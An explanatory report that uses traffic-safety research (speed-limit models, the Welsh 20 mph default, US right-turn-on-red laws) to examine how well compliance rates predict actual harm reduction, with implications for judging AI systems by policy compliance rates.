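# How well rule compliance predicts harm reduction: evidence from traffic safety and its use in evaluating AI systems

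## What would it mean for compliance to predict harm reduction?

Legislators set speed limits to prevent deaths and injuries, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems write usage policies to prevent damage to people, property and other systems. In both fields, people who evaluate safety often report how frequently drivers or systems follow the rules. They can count compliance now, whereas harm may be rare, slow to appear or hard to see. This practice assumes that harm falls when compliance rises. Traffic researchers have measured both for decades, so their data can be used to test that assumption for roads.

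*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Big Data to Enhance Safety Analysis* (2025), a National Academies guide for American road agencies, describes crash-based evaluation as reactive because analysts need years of death and injury records to identify an unsafe location. Severe crashes are also spread across the road network, and very few locations have had several. A junction might have one fatal crash in ten years, while a camera there might record hundreds of red-light violations in a month. When researchers use something easier to observe in place of the outcome they care about, they call it a surrogate measure. Near misses are one example from the guide. A compliance rate is another candidate, and statisticians have formal tests for whether such a substitute works.

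### Basic terms

In this report, a rule is a stated requirement that an observer can check case by case, such as stopping at a red light, staying under 50 km/h, or declining to write malware. The compliance rate is the share of observed cases in which the actor followed the rule. A violation is a case in which the actor broke the rule, whether or not anyone got hurt. Harm is the outcome the rule is meant to prevent. Exposure is the number of occasions on which harm could occur, such as miles driven or sessions run with an AI system. Developers of AI systems usually report a policy compliance rate, which is the share of test cases in which a judge (a person or another model) classifies the system's behaviour as following a written policy.

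Exposure is the easiest of these to forget. A busy road has more crashes and more violations than a quiet one simply because more people use it. Rune Elvik of Norway's Institute of Transport Economics accounts for this by measuring violations in kilometres, so that a kilometre driven over the speed limit is one violation-kilometre. *Oppdagelsesrisiko for trafikkforseelser* (Elvik, 2024), a report on the risk of getting caught, calculates that Norwegian authorities mostly detect between 1 and 60 cases per million violation-kilometres. Even at 60, a driver covers almost 16,700 km in violation per detection, which is more than most Norwegian motorists drive in a year. A compliance rate therefore has to come from observing traffic, because the number of fines depends too much on how hard the police look for violations.

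### Three claims that sound alike

"Compliance reduces harm" can mean any of the following:

- Between actors: those who comply more cause less harm than those who comply less.
- Within an actor: a given driver or system causes less harm when complying than when not.
- Effect of a change: a measure that raises compliance lowers total harm.

People who follow a rule can cause less harm than people who break it, even if the rule itself prevents no harm. Suppose drivers who keep their registration papers in order crash less than drivers who don't. Careful people probably keep their papers in order and also drive more safely, and forcing other drivers to update their papers wouldn't prevent any crashes.

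Comparing a driver with the same driver at another time removes much of this problem, since temperament and skill stay roughly constant. In 2003, Redelmeier, Tibshirani and Evans used this design, called a case-crossover study, to examine traffic convictions. Travelwest's *Traffic-law enforcement & its relationship with risk of death from crashes* reports their finding that each conviction lowered the relative risk of death by 35% over the next month. But a conviction is only an indirect sign of compliance. Some convicted drivers may have obeyed more rules that month, and some may just have driven less.

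Neither comparison settles what happens to harm when a law, a fine or a new round of AI training raises compliance. Delgado, Ebert and colleagues (2024) tested ways of raising compliance in *Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving*. They randomly assigned 2,020 customers of an American car insurer to a control group or one of five schemes of feedback and payments for seven weeks, and a phone app recorded their behaviour. Three of the schemes, all of which combined feedback with payments, cut handheld use by 15% to 21%. None reduced hard braking or hard acceleration, but the trial was too small to tell us much about either, and the team had no access to crash claims. The trial is good evidence that feedback and payments change drivers' phone use, but to infer that crashes would fall, Delgado and colleagues had to rely on other people's estimates of how dangerous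 it is to glance at a phone.

That last step may fail. *Rethinking Cell Phone Use While Driving*, a 2021 paper on young drivers, reviews evidence that phone use raises crash risk and that bans reduce some phone use. But the evidence that bans reduce crashes is inconsistent. One analysis of insurance claims found no benefit even where police visibly enforced the ban. Weak enforcement elsewhere could partly explain the inconsistency. Another possibility in the paper is that people who often use their phones while driving also take other risks, in which case they would still be risky drivers without the phone.

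Other road users may also respond. Laurent, Sangnier and Treibich (2021), in *Traffic safety and norms of compliance with rules*, model drivers at a junction with traffic lights, where a fraction c of drivers stop at red. Dangerous meetings occur with probability 1 − c, so they become rarer as compliance rises. But drivers who expect others to stop also pay less attention, which makes each remaining meeting more likely to end in a crash. Depending on which effect is stronger, crashes either fall steadily as c rises or first rise and then fall. Road deaths follow the second pattern in their data from 40 countries. The mechanism is more useful than this finding, which I would not put much weight on as evidence about policy. "Compliance" in the data is the share of survey respondents who call an offence such as speeding or fare-dodging "never justifiable", and the countries differ in many other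 ways.

A regulator deciding whether to lower a limit, install cameras or demand a minimum policy compliance rate needs to know the effect of the change, as does an AI developer deciding whether to train the next version to comply more. The between-actor claim is enough for someone who only has to choose among existing actors, such as an insurer pricing drivers or a hospital picking one of two AI systems, provided that the ranking holds in the conditions where the actor will operate. Within-actor evidence helps to show whether the rule serves a purpose, and it provides a number used in the next calculation.

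### How much harm a violation accounts for

A plain compliance rate gives every violation the same weight. The attributable fraction, a measure from epidemiology, weights by danger. It is the share of all harm that would disappear if a given violation stopped, provided the violation causes the extra risk. Mansournia and Altman (2018), in *Population attributable fraction*, write it as (O − E)/O, where O is the observed number of cases and E is the number expected without the risk factor. In their example, Richard Doll counted 11,189 lung cancer deaths in England and Wales and expected 1,875 without smoking, which makes the fraction 83%.

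Often nobody has observed E directly. Morton Levin, also working on smoking and lung cancer, introduced a formula that needs only two inputs:

p(R − 1) / (1 + p(R − 1))

Here p is the share of cases with a violation, and R is the relative risk, which is the risk of harm in a case with the violation divided by the risk in a case without it. If B is the risk in a compliant case, the risk in a case with a violation is RB, and the average risk across all cases is (1 − p)B + pRB = B(1 + p(R − 1)). If every case were compliant, the average would drop by Bp(R − 1) to B. Dividing that drop by the original average cancels B and gives Levin's formula.

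A mild violation that drivers commit in 40% of cases and that raises risk by a tenth has p = 0.4 and R = 1.1. Then p(R − 1) is 0.04, so the violation accounts for 0.04/1.04, or about 4%, of all harm. For a dangerous violation that occurs in 1% of cases and multiplies risk by 20, p(R − 1) is 0.19, so it accounts for 0.19/1.19, or about 16%.

| | Common, mild violation | Rare, dangerous violation |
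|---|---|---|
| Compliance rate | 60% | 99% |
| Relative risk | 1.1 | 20 |
| Share of harm cases that involve the violation | 42% | 17% |
| Attributable fraction | 4% | 16% |

So the rule with 99% compliance leaves about four times as much avoidable harm as the rule with 60%. Crash reports can likewise make the mild violation seem more harmful than it is, because it is present in 42% of harmful cases but also in 40% of all cases.

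A relative risk of 20 is high, but real violations come close to it. Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016), which used recordings of everyday driving that included more than 900 crashes, reports a relative risk of about 13 for travelling well above the speed limit. If drivers did that in 1% of cases, and all of the extra risk came from the speed, speeding would account for about 11% of harm.

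Real programmes rarely eliminate a violation. Mansournia and Altman point to the generalised impact fraction, which measures the proportional fall in harm when a risk factor is reduced rather than eliminated. With the same invented numbers, cutting the mild violation from 40% of cases to 10% raises compliance by 30 percentage points and removes about 3% of harm. Halving the dangerous violation raises compliance by only half a percentage point but removes 8% of harm.

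Evidence from road enforcement seems to support this. According to the European Commission's road-safety guidance, major reviews concluded that police reduce crashes more when they target a few high-risk violations than when they enforce traffic law in general. But *Assessing the efficiency of priorities for traffic law enforcement in Norway* (Elvik, Sogge et al., 2012) found that drivers in Norway were no more likely to be caught for the violations that contribute most to deaths and injuries than for other violations.

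R has to be causal. People who speed may also drive tired or drunk, and a crude comparison attributes that added risk to speeding. *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction* (Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) gives an invented medical example in which high blood pressure accounts for 20% of disease, but people with high blood pressure also exercise less. Levin's formula gives 27% with the crude relative risk of 1.83 and 18% with the correct causal value of 1.5. The second result is still wrong because the formula assumes that violators and non-violators would face equal risk if nobody violated. Olli Miettinen's alternative avoids this second error by multiplying the share of harmful cases that involve the violation by (R − 1)/R.

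Even the better formula can't correct a relative risk taken from the wrong comparison. In *Estimation of the population attributable fraction of road-related injuries*, Khosravi Shadmani, Soori and colleagues (2016) applied it to 70,963 crashes on rural roads in Iran. Speeding was present in 30% of fatal crashes and the odds ratio, used in place of R, was 3.32, so the formula attributed 21% of deaths to speeding. But the data included only crashes, so the ratio measures how much deadlier a crash is when someone was speeding. It doesn't account for crashes that lower speeds would have prevented, so the 21% could be far from the true share.

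Better data would not solve a further problem. Levine (2007), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, argues that the fraction is meaningful as a forecast only if someone can name an intervention that would lower the exposed group's risk to that of everyone else and change nothing else. Levine writes about obesity, where persuasion and liposuction might remove the same weight but have very different effects on mortality. Similarly, speed limiters, roadside cameras and higher fines could produce equal compliance rates but different numbers of crashes. Fractions for different causes can also sum to more than 100%, because a crash can have several necessary causes and removing any one of them would have prevented it.

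Even perfect compliance would leave much of the harm. Elvik (1997) estimated that if all Norwegian road users obeyed all traffic laws, deaths would fall by about 48% and injuries by about 27%. The estimate is old, and cars and roads have changed since.

### How researchers estimate what a measure does

Traffic researchers prefer to estimate the effect of a safety measure by studying places where it was introduced. The simplest design is a before-and-after study, which compares crash counts at a junction before and after it gets a stop sign or signal. Traffic volumes, weather and vehicles also change in the meantime, so a better version adds a comparison group of similar sites without the measure. If crashes fell by 20% at the treated sites and by 10% at the others, researchers attribute only the difference to the measure.

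A subtler error comes from how agencies choose sites. They tend to treat places that have just had unusually many crashes, and such places tend to have fewer later even if nobody does anything, an effect called regression to the mean. Imagine 1,000 identical junctions, each with an average of two random crashes a year. In a given year, about 53 of them will have five or more crashes, with an average of 5.4. The next year, those 53 will average two. If an agency had put new signs at all 53, it would see crashes fall by 63% and might credit the signs, even if they had no effect.

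This problem has affected official figures. According to a report for FDOT, Florida's transport department, the state, like many others, calculated its crash reductions from simple before-and-after counts at sites picked for their high crash numbers. A comparison group helps only if its sites had an equally bad year. The report also reviewed the empirical Bayes method, which reduces the effect of a single unusual year. Analysts combine a site's own count with the number expected from similar sites and use the result as the "before" figure.

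Researchers express the result as a crash modification factor, which is the number of crashes expected with the measure divided by the number expected without it. A factor of 0.7 means 30% fewer crashes, and anything above 1 means more. The CMF Clearinghouse's *User Guide*, which accompanies a US federal database of these factors, gives the example of a junction with stop signs where 5.2 crashes are expected each year. Installing a traffic signal has a factor of 0.56, which lowers the expected number to 2.9. People can use the factor without knowing the compliance rate, because the crash counts already include any crashes caused by drivers who run the signal.

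A factor covers only the crashes used to calculate it, however. The CMF Clearinghouse's *About CMFs* describes a junction with 100 angle crashes, in which one vehicle hits the side of another, and 500 rear-end crashes a year. A measure with a factor of 0.80 for angle crashes and 1.10 for rear-end crashes reduces the first to 80 and increases the second to 550. An evaluator who counted only angle crashes would record a 20% improvement, even though total crashes rose from 600 to 630. Such a shift of harm to another form, place or actor is called displacement.

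## Do lower speed limits prevent injuries when many drivers exceed them?

A lower speed limit can prevent injuries only if drivers slow down, but they don't have to slow down all the way to the new limit. Researchers therefore measure how much a new limit changes average traffic speed, then estimate how many crashes that change prevents. They don't need the compliance rate for either step.

### How crashes depend on average speed

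The Power Model, which the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson set out in 2004, relates crashes to mean speed:

Y₁ = Y₀ × (V₁ / V₀)^α

V₀ and V₁ are the mean speeds before and after a change, and Y₀ and Y₁ are the corresponding numbers of crashes. The higher the exponent α, the more sensitive crashes are to speed. Nilsson argued from the laws of physics that α should be 2 for injury crashes and 4 for fatal crashes. In this model, a 10% drop in speed reduces crashes by the same percentage on a slow street as on a motorway.

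In the Exponential Model, the effect depends on the change in km/h instead:

Y₁ = Y₀ × e^(β(V₁ − V₀))

In *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*, Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues (2019) estimated α and β from studies published after 2000. They included only studies that reported mean speeds before and after a change in a speed limit or its enforcement, along with the effect on crashes or casualties. They left out studies of speed humps and chicanes, which change the road as well as the speed. The remaining studies provided 18 estimates for deaths and 31 for injury crashes, from 13 countries. The last two columns below apply their coefficients to a street where mean speed falls from 50 to 45 km/h.

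| Outcome | α | β (per km/h) | Power Model | Exponential Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 5.5 | 0.08 | −44% | −33% |
| Injury crashes | 3.9 | 0.06 | −34% | −26% |

If mean speed fell from 100 to 95 km/h instead, the Power Model would predict only 18% fewer injury crashes, while the Exponential Model would still predict 26%.

Both models explain more than 90% of the variance, partly because of the method. Elvik and colleagues sorted the estimates into bands by initial speed, averaged the exponents in each band, and chained the results into a single curve running down from 125 km/h. This almost guarantees a smooth curve. The individual studies agree much less. For streets with initial speeds around 55 km/h, the exponents for injury crashes range from about 1.4 at British speed cameras to 10.3 in a Canadian city that lowered its residential limit.

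The injury estimates have a weighted average exponent of about 2.4, well below the 3.9 from the curve. Correcting for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals not to publish unwelcome results, lowers it to 2.2. Two evaluations of speed cameras in the Australian state of Victoria carry more than 40% of the weight in that average, and both imply exponents below 1. So 3.9 is a reasonable central estimate for a typical road, but a forecast for any particular place could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

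An earlier review by Elvik put the exponent for injury crashes at about 2.1. Elvik and colleagues suggest that newer cars may have made speed matter more. For example, electronic stability control and emergency brake assistance might let a driver just avoid an obstacle at 50 km/h but not at 55, when without them the driver might have hit it at either speed.

### Limits that drivers only partly follow

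In the studies behind these coefficients, cutting a limit by 10 km/h usually lowered mean speed by only 2 to 4 km/h. For example, when South Australia cut its default urban limit from 60 to 50 km/h, mean speed on one group of roads fell from 55.8 to 52.0 km/h. The average driver there was now breaking the limit instead of obeying it, but injury crashes on those roads fell by 23%.

After the speed limit in the Canadian city fell from 50 to 40 km/h, mean speed dropped by 3 km/h to 47.2 km/h, still above the new limit, and injury crashes halved. Both models predict a much smaller reduction in crashes for that change in speed, so something else probably contributed. Still, it would be hard to argue that the lower limit failed because drivers exceeded it.

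Drivers sometimes ignore a new limit almost entirely. Elvik and colleagues include an American study, by Gayah, Donnell and others, of roads where authorities had set limits below what engineers recommended:

| Length of road | Limit (km/h) | Mean speed (km/h) | Injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 km | 80 → 72 | 81.7 → 72.2 | −39% |
| 5 km | 83 → 67 | 93.2 → 87.1 | +45% |
| 16 km | 113 → 89 | 103.8 → 103.3 | +100% |

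The largest cut, of 24 km/h, barely changed how fast people drove. Crashes there doubled, but that estimate is too imprecise to show that the new limit did harm, and it gives no sign that the limit helped. The middle row is harder to explain, because crashes rose even though traffic slowed down. Perhaps some drivers obeyed and others didn't, which would have widened the gap between the slowest and fastest vehicles. Neither model accounts for this, since both use only mean speed.

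### Wales

On 17 September 2023, Wales cut the default limit from 30 to 20 mph on restricted roads, which are mostly residential or busy pedestrian streets with street lights. The length of road with a 20 mph limit rose from 870 km to about 13,000 km. Some roads kept their 30 mph limit.

Transport for Wales' *Vehicle speed monitoring data* covers 38 sites on main through roads where the limit was lowered from 30 to 20 mph, with about 6 million vehicles in each monitoring period. Few of these roads had humps or other physical restrictions. Mean speed was 28.5 mph in summer 2023, just before the change, and 24.5 mph the following winter. It then rose to 25.2 mph by summer 2025.

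A task force advised in 2020 that any reduction in speed would help, even if average speeds stayed above 20 mph. The Welsh Government quoted this advice when it released early speed data. The task force also expected speeds to keep falling as people got used to the limit, but speeds have not kept falling so far.

The Power Model predicts that a drop in speed from 28.5 to 25.2 mph would reduce injury crashes by 38%, since (25.2/28.5)^3.9 is 0.62. The Exponential Model predicts a 27% reduction for the same drop of 5.3 km/h, since e^(−0.06 × 5.3) is 0.73. For deaths, the Power Model predicts a 49% reduction and the Exponential Model predicts 35%.

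Police-recorded injury collisions on 20 and 30 mph roads fell 22%, from 1,886 in 2022 to 1,469 in 2025, according to the Welsh Government. Statisticians combine the two limits because so many roads changed from 30 to 20 mph. Counted separately, collisions on 20 mph roads would have risen sharply because there were 15 times as many kilometres of them.

Some of that fall might have happened anyway. Senedd Research's *What impact has 20mph had on road safety in Wales?* (2026), from the Welsh Parliament's research service, compares Wales with England and Scotland, where 20 mph limits remain a matter for individual highway authorities. Using averages over four quarters to smooth out the seasons, it finds that collisions on 20 and 30 mph roads changed as follows between the second quarter of 2023 and the end of 2024:

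- Wales: −22.5%
- England: −4.7%
- Scotland: +1.5%

If collisions on the slower Welsh roads would otherwise have followed the English trend, the policy reduced them by 19% (1 − 0.775/0.953). If they would have followed the Scottish trend, it reduced them by 24%. Collisions on other Welsh roads barely changed over the same period, which suggests that the cause was specific to the slower roads.

| Estimate | Change in injury collisions |
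|---|---|
| Power Model, α = 3.9 | −38% |
| Exponential Model, β = 0.06 | −27% |
| Power Model, α = 2.4 (average of the studies) | −25% |
| Observed, 2022 to 2025 | −22% |
| Observed to end of 2024, net of the English trend | −19% |
| Observed to end of 2024, net of the Scottish trend | −24% |

The prediction correctly indicated a fall but overestimated its size, at least with the preferred coefficients. The raw fall implies an exponent of about 2.0, the value Nilsson originally proposed.

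The gap may have several causes. Initial speeds in the studies that Elvik and colleagues used went no lower than 47 km/h, while Welsh traffic slowed from 46 km/h to 41, so applying the models to Wales means extrapolating slightly beyond their data. The observed fall also includes collisions on roads whose limit never changed.

The most important reason may be that the speed data come from main through roads. Traffic on narrow residential streets was probably already slower and had less room to slow down. Transport for Wales' *20mph National Monitoring Report* (2025) found longer average journey times in 57 of 60 comparisons on 15 routes, mostly by no more than two minutes, which suggests that speeds also fell beyond the monitoring sites. But there is no representative average speed for all the affected roads, and there are no official figures for traffic volume by speed limit. Total traffic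 in Wales reached a record in 2025, so a general decline in driving can't explain the fall in collisions, though some drivers may have switched from 20 mph roads to faster ones.

### How firm is the Welsh result?

The fall from 1,886 to 1,469 is far too large to be chance. A bigger worry is that collisions on these roads had already been declining for a decade before the limit changed. England is also an imperfect guide to what would have happened without the change, because total road casualties since 2015 have fallen by 47% in Wales and only 29% in England. Part of that difference comes from the 20 mph policy, but if the rest reflects an older Welsh trend, the 19% estimate is somewhat too high. Regression to the mean is less of a problem than usual, since Wales changed the limit nearly everywhere instead of picking streets that had just had a bad year.

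The Office for Statistics Regulation's *OSR explainer* recommends comparing three years of collisions before the change with three years after, and being sceptical of confident claims about cause. The official evaluation's final report is not due until 2029.

Collisions on 20 and 30 mph roads also rose by 2% in 2025, from 1,445 to 1,469. Speeds were rising slightly at the time, so the models would predict a small increase. But yearly counts of this size typically differ by around 54 through chance alone, so an increase of 24 is weak evidence that the benefit was fading.

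The next figures, however, showed a fall in collisions. *Welsh road casualties fall 35% on 20mph and 30mph roads* (Browning, 2026) reports 299 collisions on these roads from April to June 2026, 37% fewer than the 477 in the same months of 2023. In the Welsh Government's *Road collisions and casualties continue to fall*, the deputy transport minister, Mark Hooper, called the figures "more evidence" that the limit was making roads safer.

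But collisions on all Welsh roads fell by 27% over the same three years. Since 20 and 30 mph roads have accounted for roughly half of all collisions, those on faster roads must have fallen by around 15%, even though their limits hadn't changed. Lee Waters, the former minister who oversaw the policy, told Browning that casualties had not fallen on Welsh roads not covered by the policy, which was true up to the end of 2024 but doesn't fit the figures for the new quarter. Relative to the faster roads, collisions on 20 and 30 mph roads fell by about 25%, close to the earlier estimates.

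The new count may also rise. Provisional quarterly figures are often too low, according to *Police recorded road collisions and casualties*, a Welsh Government report on data quality. Peters (2026) reports in *Wales has just had its fewest spring road crashes on record* that statisticians have queried injury records from South Wales Police.

Serious injuries are harder to track because police changed how they record them. Officers used to judge whether an injury was serious, but many forces now use a list of injuries instead, according to the Welsh Government's *Chief statistician’s update* (2026). The new system classifies more injuries as serious but doesn't affect the total number of collisions or deaths. Dyfed-Powys Police adopted it in May 2023, four months before the new limit, and South Wales Police followed in November 2025.

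Adjusting for the new system changes the results considerably. In the raw data that Senedd Research used, the number of people killed or seriously injured on 20 and 30 mph roads fell by 11.0% by the end of 2024. After adjustment, it fell by 17.4%. On faster roads, the adjustment reduced the apparent increase from 21.2% to 7.4%.

Even the adjusted fall is smaller than the 23.8% drop in casualties of all kinds. Under both models, serious casualties should fall by more than the total, because lower speeds should make the remaining crashes less severe. There were few enough serious casualties that this discrepancy could be noise, but it is a reason not to claim that the data from Wales confirm the predictions for deaths.

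Evidence from before the Welsh policy was also mixed. Senedd Research cites a 2018 UK Government report that found "insufficient evidence" that 20 mph limits in residential areas had significantly changed collisions. This finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the Welsh result. If a limit lowers mean speed by only 1 mph, from 28.5 to 27.5, an exponent between 2 and 3.9 implies 7% to 13% fewer injury crashes, which would be hard to detect in a few neighbourhoods. According to official guidance cited in the Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* (2025), 20 mph limits work best where there are traffic-calming measures or average speeds are already below 24 mph.

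### What moving the limit does to the compliance rate

Before the limit fell from 30 to 20 mph, 36.1% of vehicles at the Welsh sites were travelling at 30 mph or more, so at least 63.9% were obeying it. In summer 2025, 15.2% were travelling at 19 mph or less, and adding those at exactly 20 mph might bring compliance to about 20%. Compliance, measured as the share of vehicles at or below the posted limit, therefore fell by more than 40 percentage points, while traffic slowed by 12% and injury collisions fell by 22%.

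Official reports, by contrast, show compliance more than doubling. They differ because they count a vehicle as compliant if it is travelling at 24 mph or less, a margin in line with UK enforcement practice, and apply the same cut-off to 2023, when the limit was still 30 mph.

| Definition of compliance | Summer 2023 (30 mph limit) | Summer 2025 (20 mph limit) |
|---|---|---|
| Within the posted limit | at least 64% | about 15–20% |
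| Within 4 mph of the posted limit | over 85% | 51.5% |
| At or below 24 mph | 22.6% | 51.5% |

The "over 85%" figure follows because 85% of vehicles in summer 2023 were travelling at 32.8 mph or less. The first two definitions measure compliance with whatever limit applied at the time, and both show it falling steeply. The third effectively measures speed, so it tracks harm better, but 24 mph had no legal significance on these roads before September 2023.

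The margin by which drivers can exceed the limit and still count as compliant is somewhat arbitrary. The Office for Statistics Regulation points out that Welsh police currently enforce the limit from 26 mph, so a cut-off based on Welsh practice would raise the measured compliance rate even if drivers' speeds didn't change.

Journalists and campaigners have drawn opposite conclusions from the same monitoring programme in Wales. *Wales’ first full year of 20 mph default limits* (European Transport Safety Council, 2025) reported that compliance was improving, based on a comparison of winter 2024/25 with the period before the policy. Seven months later, *Declining compliance with 20mph limits in Wales* (Clark, 2026) reported that compliance was getting worse, as newer data showed a fall from 53.8% to 51.5% since that winter. Both descriptions are accurate, but the recent fall is small compared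 with the change since 2023.

The cut-off also does not capture changes in speed among faster drivers. The share of vehicles travelling at 30 mph or more fell from 36.1% to 17.3%. A driver who slows from 35 to 27 mph is much less dangerous but still in violation under all three definitions, while one who slows from 25 to 24 mph becomes compliant on the 24 mph test but is hardly any safer.

Raising a limit can increase both speed and compliance. In 2025, Wrexham council restored the 30 mph limit at five of the Welsh monitoring sites. Mean speed there rose from 25.5 mph in July to 27.9 mph in September. With the same 4 mph margin, compliance rose from 50% to over 85%, because the limit increased by more than drivers' speeds did. For that increase in speed, the Exponential Model predicts about 26% more injury crashes and the Power Model 42%. Transport for Wales had only two weeks of data under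 the restored limit and warns against generalising from it. The dataset has no crash counts for these sites.

A Turkish study in the review by Elvik and colleagues measured crashes as well as speed. On a 114 km stretch of road, the limit rose from 100 to 110 km/h and mean speed rose from 102.0 to 105.3 km/h. The average driver went from breaking the limit to obeying it, yet injury crashes rose by 36%. In Denmark, raising the limit from 110 to 130 km/h also brought the average driver within the limit, and injury crashes rose by 20%, although that estimate is less precise.

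Raising a speed limit does not always lead to higher speeds and more injury crashes. On one Israeli road where the limit rose from 90 to 100 km/h, mean speed fell by 7 km/h for other reasons, and injury crashes fell with it, by 38%. The coefficients don't draw on any studies of raised American limits. Elvik and colleagues considered Kara Kockelman's 2006 report on that subject but left it out because they couldn't work out how much weight to give its results.

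Comparing roads by their compliance rates has the same problem. The Department for Transport measures speeds away from junctions, sharp bends and cameras, where drivers have no reason to slow down except the limit. In 2024, 43% of cars at such sites on 30 mph roads in Great Britain exceeded the limit, down from 51% in 2018. At the 20 mph sites, which are all in England, 76% of cars exceeded it. The department cautions that the 20 mph sites are few and tend to be on through routes, so they do not represent 20 mph streets in general well.

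Compliance was highest on single-carriageway roads with the national 60 mph limit, where 9% of cars exceeded the limit and the average speed was 51 mph. A safety agency that set its priorities by compliance rate would therefore put these roads last. Yet in Wales, 60 mph roads accounted for 37% of the collisions that killed or seriously injured someone in 2025, more than roads with any other limit. Without traffic figures for each limit, we can't tell how much of that share is due to the amount of traffic on these roads.

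## What happened to crashes when right turns on red became legal?

In the 1970s, American states made it legal to turn right on red after stopping. Drivers who made this turn were no longer breaking the law, but crashes between right-turning vehicles and pedestrians or cyclists rose sharply.

### How the turn became legal

Under the US "Western rule," a driver may turn right on red unless a sign prohibits it. The driver must first stop and yield to pedestrians and approaching vehicles. Los Angeles has had this rule since 1947. Many eastern states allowed the turn only at junctions with a sign permitting it, and Wisconsin didn't allow it at all.

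The Energy Policy and Conservation Act became law in December 1975. States that wanted federal assistance had to draw up an energy conservation plan, and the Department of Energy encouraged them to let drivers turn right on red instead of idling. According to *Safety Impact of Permitting Right-Turn-On-Red* (Compton and Milton, 1994), a National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) report to Congress, every state had adopted the Western rule by January 1980, although New York City kept its ban. Ohio and Wisconsin had switched in July 1975, before the Act.

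A 1976 study for the Federal Highway Administration estimated that the rule saved drivers an average of 4.6 seconds per right turn. It also concluded that crashes would increase insignificantly or not at all.

Any agency tracking how often drivers obeyed red lights would have seen compliance improve on the day of the change, even if everyone drove as before.

### Crashes before and after

*The Effect of Right-Turn-On-Red on Pedestrian and Bicyclist Accidents* (Preusser, Leaf and colleagues, 1981) examined 123,530 records of pedestrian crashes and 64,296 of cyclist crashes from New York State, Ohio, Wisconsin, New Orleans and Los Angeles. The law in Los Angeles didn't change during the study, so the team used that city only to learn what these crashes looked like under a long-standing Western rule.

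State computer files didn't show whether the light was red or green, so Preusser and colleagues counted every crash at a traffic signal in which a right-turning vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist. This total was useful because it would have stayed the same if the new law had only moved crashes from the green phase to the red phase.

They used Box-Jenkins time-series models, which account for trends and seasonal swings, to test whether the level of the monthly counts shifted at a given date.

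| Place | Western rule began | Pedestrian crashes per month | Change | Cyclist crashes per month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York State, outside New York City | January 1977 | 9.5 → 13.6 | +43% | 8.2 → 14.9 | +82% |
| Ohio | July 1975 | 8.6 → 13.6 | +57% | 3.8 → 6.7 | +80% |
| Wisconsin | July 1975 | 3.4 → 7.0 | +107% | 2.3 → 4.0 | +72% |
| New Orleans | October 1976 | 1.1 → 2.0 | +82% | no data | |

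All seven increases were statistically significant. Preusser and colleagues give the range for cyclists as 72% to 123%, but the 123% was calculated differently, as the rise in right-turn crashes as a share of all cyclist crashes in Ohio, from 1.02% to 2.27%.

In six of the seven series, the best model was a single step up in crashes when the law took effect, with no decline afterwards. The team had expected crashes to change gradually as people got used to the new rule. Only pedestrian crashes in New York State followed a different pattern, rising slightly in the first year and sharply in the second.

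Right turns on red stayed illegal in New York City, so the city can be compared with its suburbs. Pedestrian crashes with right-turning vehicles rose by 13% in the city and by 61% in the suburbs. If suburban crashes would otherwise have followed the city's trend, the law increased them by about 42% (1.61/1.13). Elsewhere in the state, pedestrian crashes involving left turns or other manoeuvres at signals barely changed, so a general increase in walking or driving probably doesn't explain the rise.

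However, the study has no counts of right turns from before and after the change, and some drivers may have chosen new routes to take advantage of the rule. Preusser and colleagues doubt that additional turns explain much of the rise in crashes, since right turns would have had to increase by 50% to 100% almost immediately.

The size of the effect in any one place is also uncertain. CMF Clearinghouse's *CMF / CRF Details* lists a crash modification factor of 2.07 from the study, which matches the 107% increase in Wisconsin. Its adjusted standard error is 0.51, so the true factor could plausibly be from about 1.1 to 3.1. The evidence that the law raised crashes is much stronger than this one estimate, because crashes rose in every place and at three different dates.

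### Looking left

To find out how these crashes happened, Preusser and colleagues read police reports, including more than 1,000 on crashes in which the driver was turning on red. In 67% of those involving pedestrians and 75% of those involving cyclists, the victim came from the driver's right.

A driver waiting to turn right on red has to look left for a gap in traffic. A pedestrian on the right gets a green light, sees a stationary car and starts to cross in front of it. The driver pulls out, still looking left. Drivers often told police that they never saw the person they hit. Most of the cyclists who came from the right were riding on the wrong side of the road, where drivers were even less likely to look.

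A driver who hits a pedestrian while turning right on red has still broken a rule, since the law requires drivers to yield to pedestrians. But the old rule was easier to follow, because drivers only had to notice that the light was red, whereas now they have to watch in two directions at once. Legalising the turn made failing to yield, a more dangerous violation, more likely.

Some of the crashes on red replaced crashes on green. Preusser and colleagues estimated that drivers turning right on red hit about 22 pedestrians a month in New York State, Ohio and Wisconsin together after the change. But the number hit in all right turns rose by only about 13 a month. The other nine or so crashes would probably have happened anyway, mostly on green. This estimate is rough because at least a third of the police reports didn't establish the colour of the light.

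### A large increase in a small number

In the three states combined, crashes with right-turning vehicles at signals rose from 1.47% to 2.28% of all pedestrian crashes and from 1.40% to 2.79% of all cyclist crashes. If the law had no effect on other crashes, it increased total pedestrian crashes by about 0.8% and total cyclist crashes by about 1.4%.

The four places where the law changed had about 162 more pedestrian crashes a year, or roughly six per million residents. The three states had about 137 more cyclist crashes. Turns on red accounted for between 1% and 3% of all pedestrian and cyclist crashes.

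Few of the victims died, because drivers were pulling away from a stop. Of 526 pedestrian crashes on red in Los Angeles, three were fatal and 24 caused serious injuries. Preusser and colleagues found no deaths among the cyclists hit by drivers turning on red in the three states.

Counting all crashes together can hide the effect of legalizing right turns on red. In 1979, an association of state highway officials studied 732 junctions in 14 cities and found no overall increase in crashes after the turn became legal. Crashes involving right-turning vehicles had risen by 37%, but they were too small a share of all crashes for the increase to show up in the total.

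*Right-Turn-on-Red Laws and Motor Vehicle Crashes* (Zador, 1984) reviewed the evidence available by then. According to Compton and Milton, Zador estimated that allowing the turn raised all right-turning crashes by about 23%, those involving pedestrians by about 60% and those involving cyclists by about 100%. These figures agree fairly well with the 1981 study, which the review included.

Compton and Milton argued in 1994 that such estimates should not be applied to current conditions, because vehicles, traffic volumes and driver behaviour had changed in the two decades since the laws did. They also pointed out that the percentages looked large partly because the original numbers were small, and that the earlier researchers had counted all right turns at signals, not just those on red.

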